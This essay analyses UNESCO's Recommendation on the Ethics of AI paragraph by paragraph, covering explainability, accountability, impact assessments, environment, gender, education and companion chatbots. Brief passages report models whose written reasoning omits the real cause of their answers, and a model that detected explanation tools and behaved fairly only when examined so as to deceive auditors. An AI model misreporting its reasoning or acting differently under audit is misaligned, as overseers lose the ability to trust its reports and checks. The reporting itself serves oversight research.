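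Under paragraph 38, organisations should tell people when AI made or informed a decision. People should be able to get the reasons for any decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. The experts' 2020 draft gave people a "right to be aware" of algorithmic decisions, but it did not cover decisions that AI merely informed or provide for human review. Delegates removed the word "right" here in the same compromise that kept it for privacy. People probably gained more from the final text than they lost, because the Recommendation is voluntary and calling something a right would not make it easier to enforce.

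Paragraph 39 adds that serious threats to human rights may require "the sharing of code or datasets". Singapore objected that the sentence did not specify who would receive them, so sharing could violate privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity. The other delegates considered the sentence important and kept it. Singapore's worry is justified if sharing means publication, but the wording would also allow a company to show its code only to an expert sworn to secrecy by a court.

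A true explanation of a decision can leave out something the person needs to know. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under fixed rules, including simplified versions of American benefit and housing rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home. Either fact made it ineligible, but one model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the authority would refuse it because of the home.

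Where several rules applied to a refusal, 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason would still have left the applicant refused again. The strongest models gave a workable explanation in 92% to 99% of these refusals. Asking for every reason also helped the weaker models. Paragraph 38 of the Recommendation refers to "the reasons" in the plural, which a housing authority should take to mean all of them.

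### Can anyone explain a large language model?

In Arunkumar's experiment the rules were known, and the models only had to report them. Explaining a decision that a language model makes itself is much harder. Under paragraph 40, AI actors "should commit to ensuring that the algorithms developed are explainable", a sentence that was not in the 2020 draft. The paragraph also describes explainability as understanding how "each algorithmic building block" contributes to the result. That is easy for a short decision tree, which a person can follow step by step, but a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers that nobody chose individually.

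Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the simplest ways to find out how a model reached an answer, asking it or reading the reasoning it writes first, are unreliable without further checks. Researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, while it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a memorised table for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one, and did not mention the table.

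In other experiments, researchers included a suggested answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from 2025, and some researchers think such tests exaggerate the problem. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports similar omissions without suggested answers. A model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a hit but left out an important cause of the choice.

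Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations, which is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers built a "replacement model", which swaps some of the original model's parts for ones that are easier to understand, and traced how it produced simple behaviours. This gives real insight, but two networks can produce the same answer in different ways, so an explanation of the replacement may not be true of the original. The method also takes a lot of computing power. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, training the substitute parts for a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, can take thousands of hours of processor time. The survey concludes that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do.

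Explanations of much smaller networks have also turned out to be incomplete. In 2023 a team explained how networks had learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Another team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and in 2025 a third found gaps in both accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "not yet a compliance instrument". The main difficulty for regulators is verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, which *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes as largely unsolved, even for models that anyone can download.

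No large language model can meet the explainability standard in paragraph 40 if "each algorithmic building block" is taken literally. Under paragraph 70, however, governments should consider the "feasibility" of each system when they set explainability requirements, so they could demand less of these models. This creates a risk that a company could build a system nobody understands and then claim that explaining it is not feasible. The 2020 draft was more explicit about the problem and included a question about the trade-offs between accuracy and explainability.

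The excuse would be better if it depended on what is at stake. A housing authority can apply its rules with an ordinary program that officials can check step by step, and use a language model only to write the letter. It has no good reason to let the language model decide. An asylum office that needs a translation from a rare language may have no alternative that officials can check this way. It can still measure how often the translations are wrong, tell applicants that it used AI, and let them correct mistakes. Barez and colleagues take a similar view in their survey, where they would generally let developers release systems that meet well-defined practical thresholds but make exceptions for high-stakes fields.

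### Responsibility and accountability

Paragraph 42 covers responsibility, meaning who should answer for an AI system, and paragraph 43 covers accountability, meaning the arrangements that make them answer. People and organisations should bear responsibility "corresponding to their role", a phrase that was missing from the 2020 draft. Because the Recommendation counts users as AI actors, a tenant who used a faulty chatbot might seem as responsible as the company that sold it if the phrase were left out.

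Paragraph 43 calls for oversight, impact assessment, audit, due diligence and protection for whistle-blowers. Systems should also be auditable, so that outsiders can examine them, and traceable, so that records show how a result came about. A system can be traceable even when nobody can explain its results. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, might misread an email and cancel a family's housing application. Even if nobody can explain the misreading, a good log will show the email, the command that cancelled the application and the name of the clerk who approved it. The authority can then restore the application and find out whether the clerk or the supplier was at fault. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that legal duties to explain what agents do will depend more on such records than on the model's written reasoning.

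Audits can fail if a company wants to deceive the auditor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research from 2020 in which a model could detect when somebody was using common explanation tools on it, and behaved fairly only then. An auditor might approve such a model. The engineers who built it would know it was unfair, but they could lose their jobs for saying so.

Audit and whistle-blower protection were both additions to the experts' list. Russia and Iran objected that the whistle-blower provision would be meaningless in their countries because their laws do not recognise whistle-blowers as a separate category. The other delegates kept it because some countries may treat whistle-blowers as a threat. Russia and Iran were right about the immediate effect, since a voluntary text cannot protect an engineer in Moscow who reports a rigged audit, but that is a better argument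 for changing their laws than for changing the Recommendation. Outside pressure may not help much either, because the indicators that Adeleke and colleagues match to accountability cover transparency, access to redress and public disclosure of government algorithms, so a country can score well on them without protecting whistle-blowers.

### Shared governance and control of data

Paragraph 47 lists who should take part in governing AI, including governments, companies, researchers, the media, human rights institutions and youth groups. This "multi-stakeholder" approach is broader than multilateral governance, in which states negotiate with one another, and paragraph 54 calls for both. Iran stated for the record that it understood the term in the sense used in the Tunis Agenda, a document from a 2005 UN summit on the information society. That agenda reserves authority over internet public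 policy to states, so on Iran's reading companies and campaigners may contribute to governing AI, but governments make the decisions.

UNESCO's own negotiations are a fair test of the principle. The rapporteur counted 102 Member States at the formal sessions, but the consultations that settled most of the text drew experts from only 70 countries, so most of UNESCO's members had nobody there. This was still a wider group than the groups that wrote other influential rules. Okolo and Raji point out that the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are spreading without the participation of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Who takes part can change what the rules cover. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 treats environmental damage and threats to African values as two of its four main kinds of risk, while the EU's Act sorts AI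 systems by how dangerous they are.

Paragraph 46 allows states to regulate data generated in their territory or passing through it, provided that they comply with international law. The 2020 draft called this power "data sovereignty", a term the adopted version drops. Under the adopted version, everyone "must" respect national sovereignty when using data, where the draft had "should". In the data policy area, paragraph 73 replaces the draft's call for oversight that "respects data sovereignty" with a call for oversight that "keeps individuals in control of their personal data".

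The interests of states and individuals can diverge when a government orders a messaging company to keep residents' messages on local servers. Local storage may protect the messages from foreign intelligence agencies, but it also makes them easier for the country's own police to obtain. Paragraph 46 allows the order only if the government respects the right to privacy, so the government should also pass a law limiting when the police may read the messages. Under a clause added to paragraph 47 after 2020, Indigenous Peoples should also be able to govern their own data where relevant. A health ministry that wants to publish an Indigenous community's genetic records should therefore get the community's agreement first.

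## What governments are asked to do in each policy area

UNESCO's Recommendation gives governments dozens of tasks across ten policy areas, not counting data policy. Some tasks are specific enough for an outsider to check, such as setting aside public money for programmes that support women. Elsewhere, the Recommendation only encourages governments to look into a subject.

### Impact assessments and UNESCO's two tools

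Under paragraphs 50 to 53 of UNESCO's Recommendation, governments should adopt a procedure, particularly for public authorities, for assessing how an AI system affects people and the environment. The assessment should cover human rights, labour rights and the effects on vulnerable groups, and it should include an external review. If a system may threaten human rights, its makers should test it broadly before releasing it on the market, in real-world conditions if needed. A real-world test can itself do harm. To avoid this, an employer could run a hiring program alongside its human recruiters for six months and compare the results without acting on the program's scores.

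UNESCO's 2020 draft called for assessments by public authorities to be open to the public. The adopted version extends this to all ethical impact assessments, but only "where appropriate". A police force could cite this qualification to withhold the assessment of its cameras, even though residents would probably want to read that one most.

In paragraph 49, UNESCO promised governments two tools, which it launched in Prague on 13 December 2022. The Ethical Impact Assessment is for checking an AI system, such as a program that sorts benefit claims, while the readiness assessment examines a whole country. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* lists five dimensions for the country assessment: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Each breaks down into indicators, some numerical and some descriptive.

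The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country was working on laws on personal data and cybersecurity but had no finished national AI strategy. UNESCO wrote India's assessment with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. It drew on consultations with more than 600 participants from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). Officials know where the gaps are and are more likely to act on a report they helped write, but they also have a reason to play the gaps down.

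Russia objected to both tools during the negotiations. It wanted UNESCO to offer them only "upon request", thought that evaluating countries was not UNESCO's job, and asked for "Ethical Impact Assessment" to be written in lower case. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, many other states replied that UNESCO regularly develops such methods and that paragraph 49 already limited the help to "interested Member States". A government that doesn't want an assessment can simply not ask for one, so Russia had little to fear. This is also the main weakness of the readiness assessment, because the governments with the most to hide are the least likely to request it.

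### Governance and cooperation

Besides prohibiting public systems that would violate human rights, governments should consider certifying AI systems and recognising one another's certificates (paragraph 56). A hospital in Ghana could then buy a program for reading X-rays that inspectors in Japan had already checked. This would save small countries a lot of money, but companies would tend to apply wherever the inspectors were most lenient.

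Paragraph 58 suggests that ministries, companies and civil society organisations consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee assessments and audits. It does not specify who may dismiss the officer, but an officer whom the head of product development can dismiss is not independent in practice.

Under paragraph 68, governments should introduce liability rules for AI, or clarify existing ones, "where necessary", a qualification missing from the 2020 draft. A country whose courts already handle faulty products well may need no new law. Clarification is more valuable when several firms are involved. If one company builds a credit model, another adjusts it and a bank uses it, a customer wrongly refused credit may spend years finding out whom to sue.

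Paragraph 69 recommends regulatory sandboxes. These usually let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, but here they are also meant to test the rules. For example, a government could ask five lenders to follow a draft disclosure rule for a year, then rewrite the rule if customers do not understand the notices. Paragraph 60 suggests a cheaper measure, making it easier for people from poorer countries to travel to international meetings on AI. A foreign ministry could do much of this by issuing visas on time.

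In the policy area on development and international cooperation, the 2020 draft's most ambitious demand was that states "develop and implement an international legal framework" for cooperation, with special attention to poorer countries (paragraph 85). The adopted version omits this paragraph, and UNESCO's rapporteur does not explain why. The adopted text still asks states to contribute expertise, funding, data and infrastructure through international organisations, but it specifies no amounts.

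UNESCO has continued to rely on appeals. In September 2026 it adopted a declaration in Riyadh with Saudi Arabia and the research centre ICAIRE, calling for stronger international cooperation on ethical, safe and sustainable AI, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). A binding framework might have given poorer countries something to enforce, but it might also have taken ten years to negotiate, and rich countries could have declined to ratify it.

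### The environment, and when not to use AI

The principle of sustainability, in paragraph 31, calls for continuous assessment of AI's effects on people, culture, the economy and the environment, measured against goals such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Under paragraph 84, the environmental assessment should include a system's carbon footprint, its energy consumption and the mining of raw materials for its hardware. The 2020 draft gave this task to governments alone. The adopted version extends it to businesses and adds that both groups should reduce the impact.

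Under paragraph 86, governments should ensure that those who make and use AI favour methods that need less data, energy and other resources. For example, a city should use a small model to sort complaints if it works as well as a large one. Governments should also require evidence that an application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards justify using it.

The 2020 draft ended there. The adopted text adds that without such evidence the precautionary principle "must be favoured", so uncertainty about possible damage is a reason to hold back. If the environmental damage is disproportionate, "AI should not be used". In the policy areas, only the prohibition in paragraph 57 is worded as strongly.

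How often this rule would prevent a use of AI depends on what the government counts as one use. Suppose a chatbot needs 0.3 watt-hours for an answer. Ten questions a day would take about as much electricity as running a kettle for five seconds, which few people would call disproportionate. The whole service, at a billion answers a day, would use about 110 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 30,000 European homes. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected this to more than double by 2030.

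The rule should therefore apply to whole services and to the data centres behind them, which paragraph 84 mentions as "data infrastructures". Officials must still decide what to weigh the damage against when judging whether it is disproportionate. Saving lives can justify the large amount of electricity a flood-forecasting model uses. Generating a new video for every visitor to an online shop is probably not justified, but the shop's owner would cite its sales, and paragraph 86 offers no way to compare sales with emissions.

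### Gender and culture

Governments should reserve money in their budgets for gender programmes and include a gender action plan in their digital policies (paragraph 88). They should also direct public research funds to companies and programmes in which women are clearly represented. Women make up 22% of the AI workforce worldwide and hold under 14% of its executive positions, according to *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025).

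Paragraph 89 is much less realistic. It asks governments to ensure that AI eliminates existing gaps between men and women, including those in pay and unpaid care. Software can help an employer discover that it pays women less, but it cannot make men do more of the unpaid care.

Paragraph 92 mainly concerns getting more girls and women into AI research and protecting them from harassment there. Russia was uncomfortable with its term "gender diversity" and proposed "gender equality" or a mention of boys and men. The other states kept the original wording, and Russia had it noted that not all countries recognise the concept. A broader phrase in the 2020 draft, which called for preventing violence against women "and all other types of gender identities", had already been replaced with "under-represented groups".

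Other international texts say far less about gender. Cupać found that the OECD's AI principles mention it once, in a passage on reducing inequalities, and that the G20 copied this passage. The G7's 2023 guiding principles and code of conduct do not mention gender explicitly. UNESCO's seven paragraphs make it harder for a government to claim that a general promise of fairness covers gender, although Cupać notes that such texts lack strong means of enforcement.

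In the policy area on culture, the Recommendation asks governments to use AI to help preserve endangered languages and to examine whether translation programs and voice assistants are driving dialects out of use. This is a risk because a speaker of a small language who gets better answers in English will switch to English. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work that a UN scientific panel published in November 2026, reports that AI models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages and that their safety protections are easier to get around in some of them. The brief points to tests that countries develop with native speakers. Such tests would show a government where a model has problems before a health service relies on it.

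The Recommendation asks governments to work with technology companies so that recommendation algorithms make local content easier to find (paragraph 98). A streaming service could do this by suggesting Senegalese films to viewers in Senegal, but a government could also use the provision to promote its own broadcaster.

The 2020 draft called only for research into who owns works that AI produces. Paragraph 99 of the adopted version makes one addition for artists and writers, saying that governments should also assess how AI affects the owners of works that companies use to train it. An illustrator whose drawings trained an image generator can therefore ask her government for a study, but the paragraph doesn't entitle her to payment or require anyone to ask her permission.

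### Schools and online speech

Under the principle of awareness and literacy (paragraphs 44 and 45), the Recommendation calls for public education about AI and the value of data, so that people can make informed decisions and resist undue influence. This education should cover how AI affects human rights. In the education policy area, the Recommendation also calls for AI ethics courses at all levels, with materials in "local languages, including indigenous languages". Russia wanted to add "minority languages" and warned that leaving them out might exclude their speakers, but the others thought "local" already covered them.

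Paragraph 104 contains the most specific demands on education, which were not in the 2020 draft. Systems that monitor pupils, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour should face "strict requirements". AI should support learning without reducing cognitive abilities, and nobody may misuse the data pupils generate, including for commercial purposes.

A school's software might predict that a 14-year-old will probably drop out. A teacher could use this to offer her extra lessons, and a wrong prediction would then waste a few afternoons. But if the school uses it to keep her out of the classes that lead to university, that decision may make a wrong prediction come true. "Strict requirements" should at least distinguish between these two uses, but the paragraph doesn't define them, so governments have to. The EU's AI Act is more definite about one kind of monitoring. It prohibits systems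 that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The 2020 draft had no policy area for communication and information, and somewhat oddly put its paragraphs on hate speech and the news media under health. In the adopted version, paragraph 113 calls for rules that make platforms promptly tell users why they removed or restricted a post and let them appeal. A journalist could then appeal if a filter mistook footage of a massacre for terrorist propaganda and removed it. Paragraph 113 does not require a person to hear the appeal, but it should when read together with paragraph 38, which covers decisions that affect people's rights.

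The adopted text also protects speech more than the draft did in other ways. The experts wanted governments to promote AI for countering hate speech and disinformation, and to ensure that nobody used AI to produce them, particularly during elections. They also wanted training data not to spread "anti-democratic ideas". Delegates or the secretariat removed all of this, and paragraph 114 relies mainly on teaching people to recognise false information. The removal denies governments an excuse for censorship, since many would call their opponents anti-democratic. But it leaves voters to detect fake recordings by themselves, and media literacy lessons offer little protection against forgeries that specialists need hours to expose.

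### Jobs, taxes and market power

Under paragraph 118, governments should arrange retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk, find ways to keep them employed in the meantime, and explore safety nets for those who cannot retrain. The adopted version added that there should be enough public money for this. It also kept the experts' advice to change tax rules if necessary to counter unemployment caused by automation.

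Replacing workers with AI can reduce tax revenue. Suppose an insurer replaces 20 clerks with software, and each clerk brought the state €6,000 a year in income tax and social contributions. The state loses €120,000 a year until they find other jobs, just when it has to pay for their retraining. With a 20% tax on profits, the insurer's annual profits would have to rise by €600,000 to make up the loss. A special tax on AI would bring in money sooner, but it would also discourage software that helps clerks do their work better. The Recommendation mentions "new taxation forms" without choosing between them.

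The wording on market power became weaker. The 2020 draft called for mechanisms to prevent the monopolisation of AI, and for governments to "regulate and intervene if such monopolies exist". Paragraph 120 of the adopted version is about preventing the abuse of dominant positions. Under the draft, a government would have had reason to act against a company simply because it controlled most of the country's AI market. Under the adopted text, it has reason to act only once the company exploits that position, for example by charging triple the price to hospitals that cannot switch to a competitor.

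The same paragraph of the Recommendation says that companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to them when they sell to countries without any. For example, a firm barred from selling an emotion detector to schools at home should not sell it to schools in those countries.

### Health and companion chatbots

The Recommendation sets its highest standard of evidence for health. Under paragraph 122, regulation should ensure that medical AI is safe, effective and "scientifically and medically proven". The experts had written "sound" instead of "proven". Where necessary, an ethics committee should review systems before clinical use. The paragraph also singles out mental health, children and young people for attention.

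The rest of the area deals largely with how people relate to machines. Governments should research whether AI contributes to depression, isolation and addiction (paragraph 124), and write guidelines for chatbots and companion robots (paragraph 125). They should also raise awareness of anthropomorphization, or treating a machine as a person (paragraph 128). Under paragraph 127, users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine, refuse the machine, and ask for human help. The option to refuse was new in the adopted version.

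Most of these concerns were already in the 2020 draft, two years before ChatGPT, and they were well founded. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's death. The long-term research in paragraph 129 matters because a lawsuit does not establish that a chatbot caused a death, and lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

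The clause on telling machines from living beings would have done little in the Florida case, because the app displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. A teenager can know that he is talking to software and still depend on it. The standard of proof in paragraph 122 would help more, but it covers only systems "related to health", and a company can sell a companion as entertainment even if many users go to it for comfort.

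Governments could close this gap by applying paragraph 51, which calls for testing before release where a system may threaten human rights. Before offering a companion chatbot to minors, a company would have to show how the chatbot responds over weeks of conversation to a child who is becoming more withdrawn, and when it brings in a person. The Recommendation identified the danger early, but its paragraphs on chatbots ask mostly for research, guidelines and awareness.

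### Too many demands?

GPD's complaint that the draft set no priorities also applies to the adopted version, which is just as broad. Paragraph 100, for example, asks governments to encourage museums to use AI to highlight their collections. GPD also warned of overlap with international bodies that already dealt with taxation, employment and health care.

There is a good case for covering so many policy areas. A health ministry can act on its own ten paragraphs without waiting for the finance ministry. A shorter text would probably have mentioned gender only once, as the OECD's does. Countries' needs also differ. A country with large data centres has more use for the environmental rules than one that rents all its computing power from abroad. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reported that the head of the Saudi data and AI authority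 likewise called at the forum for common principles, with policies that fit national priorities and cultures.

A government that sets its own priorities can start with museums and never get to policing. GPD was right that the text needed an order of priority, even if it did not need to be much shorter. The drafters could have based that order on paragraph 11, which puts human rights above everything else. The first tasks would then be to stop public systems that violate rights, test risky systems before release and compensate the people they harm. A ministry with four officials working on AI could start with these tasks and leave the rest for later.

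### What the Global Index measures

UNESCO's head, Khaled El Enany, said shortly before the Riyadh forum that countries were increasingly turning ethical principles into policies, according to QNA's *UNESCO chief says AI governance requires combined global efforts* (2026). Under the 2020 draft, UNESCO would have helped to check such claims by publishing a "comparative index", but the adopted version dropped it. The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced outside UNESCO, now does some of this checking. Its 2026 edition covers 135 countries, and governments had no say in whether their countries were included. Adeleke and colleagues match its indicators to the policy areas as follows.

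| Policy area | Matching indicators |
|---|---|
| Ethical impact assessment | Impact assessments |
| Ethical governance and stewardship | Access to public information |
| Development and international cooperation | None |
| Environment and ecosystems | Environmental impact |
| Gender | Gender equality |
| Culture | Cultural and linguistic diversity |
| Education and research | AI literacy |
| Communication and information | AI-facilitated misinformation and violence; access to public information |
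| Economy and labour | Labour protections; reskilling and upskilling |
| Health and social well-being | None |

The index covers more of the governance area than the match shows, because it also has indicators for public procurement and access to remedies. The blank for health is more serious because that area has the strictest standard of proof and the clauses on companion chatbots, although a separate indicator on children's rights may cover some policies that protect young users. None of the indicators under economy and labour concerns market dominance or taxes, and the AI literacy indicator provides little information about whether schools monitor their pupils.

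The index also mostly measures what governments have written and started. Its researchers assessed 828 government initiatives and 376 laws, strategies and other frameworks, and checked whether the frameworks had a budget, a responsible body and a monitoring plan. This is better than counting strategies, and a country loses points if its government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk by the index's criteria. But a country could still score well on impact assessments with a well-funded law that its ministries ignore. To check whether ministries follow the law, someone would have to pick, say, 50 public AI systems at random and ask for the assessment of each.
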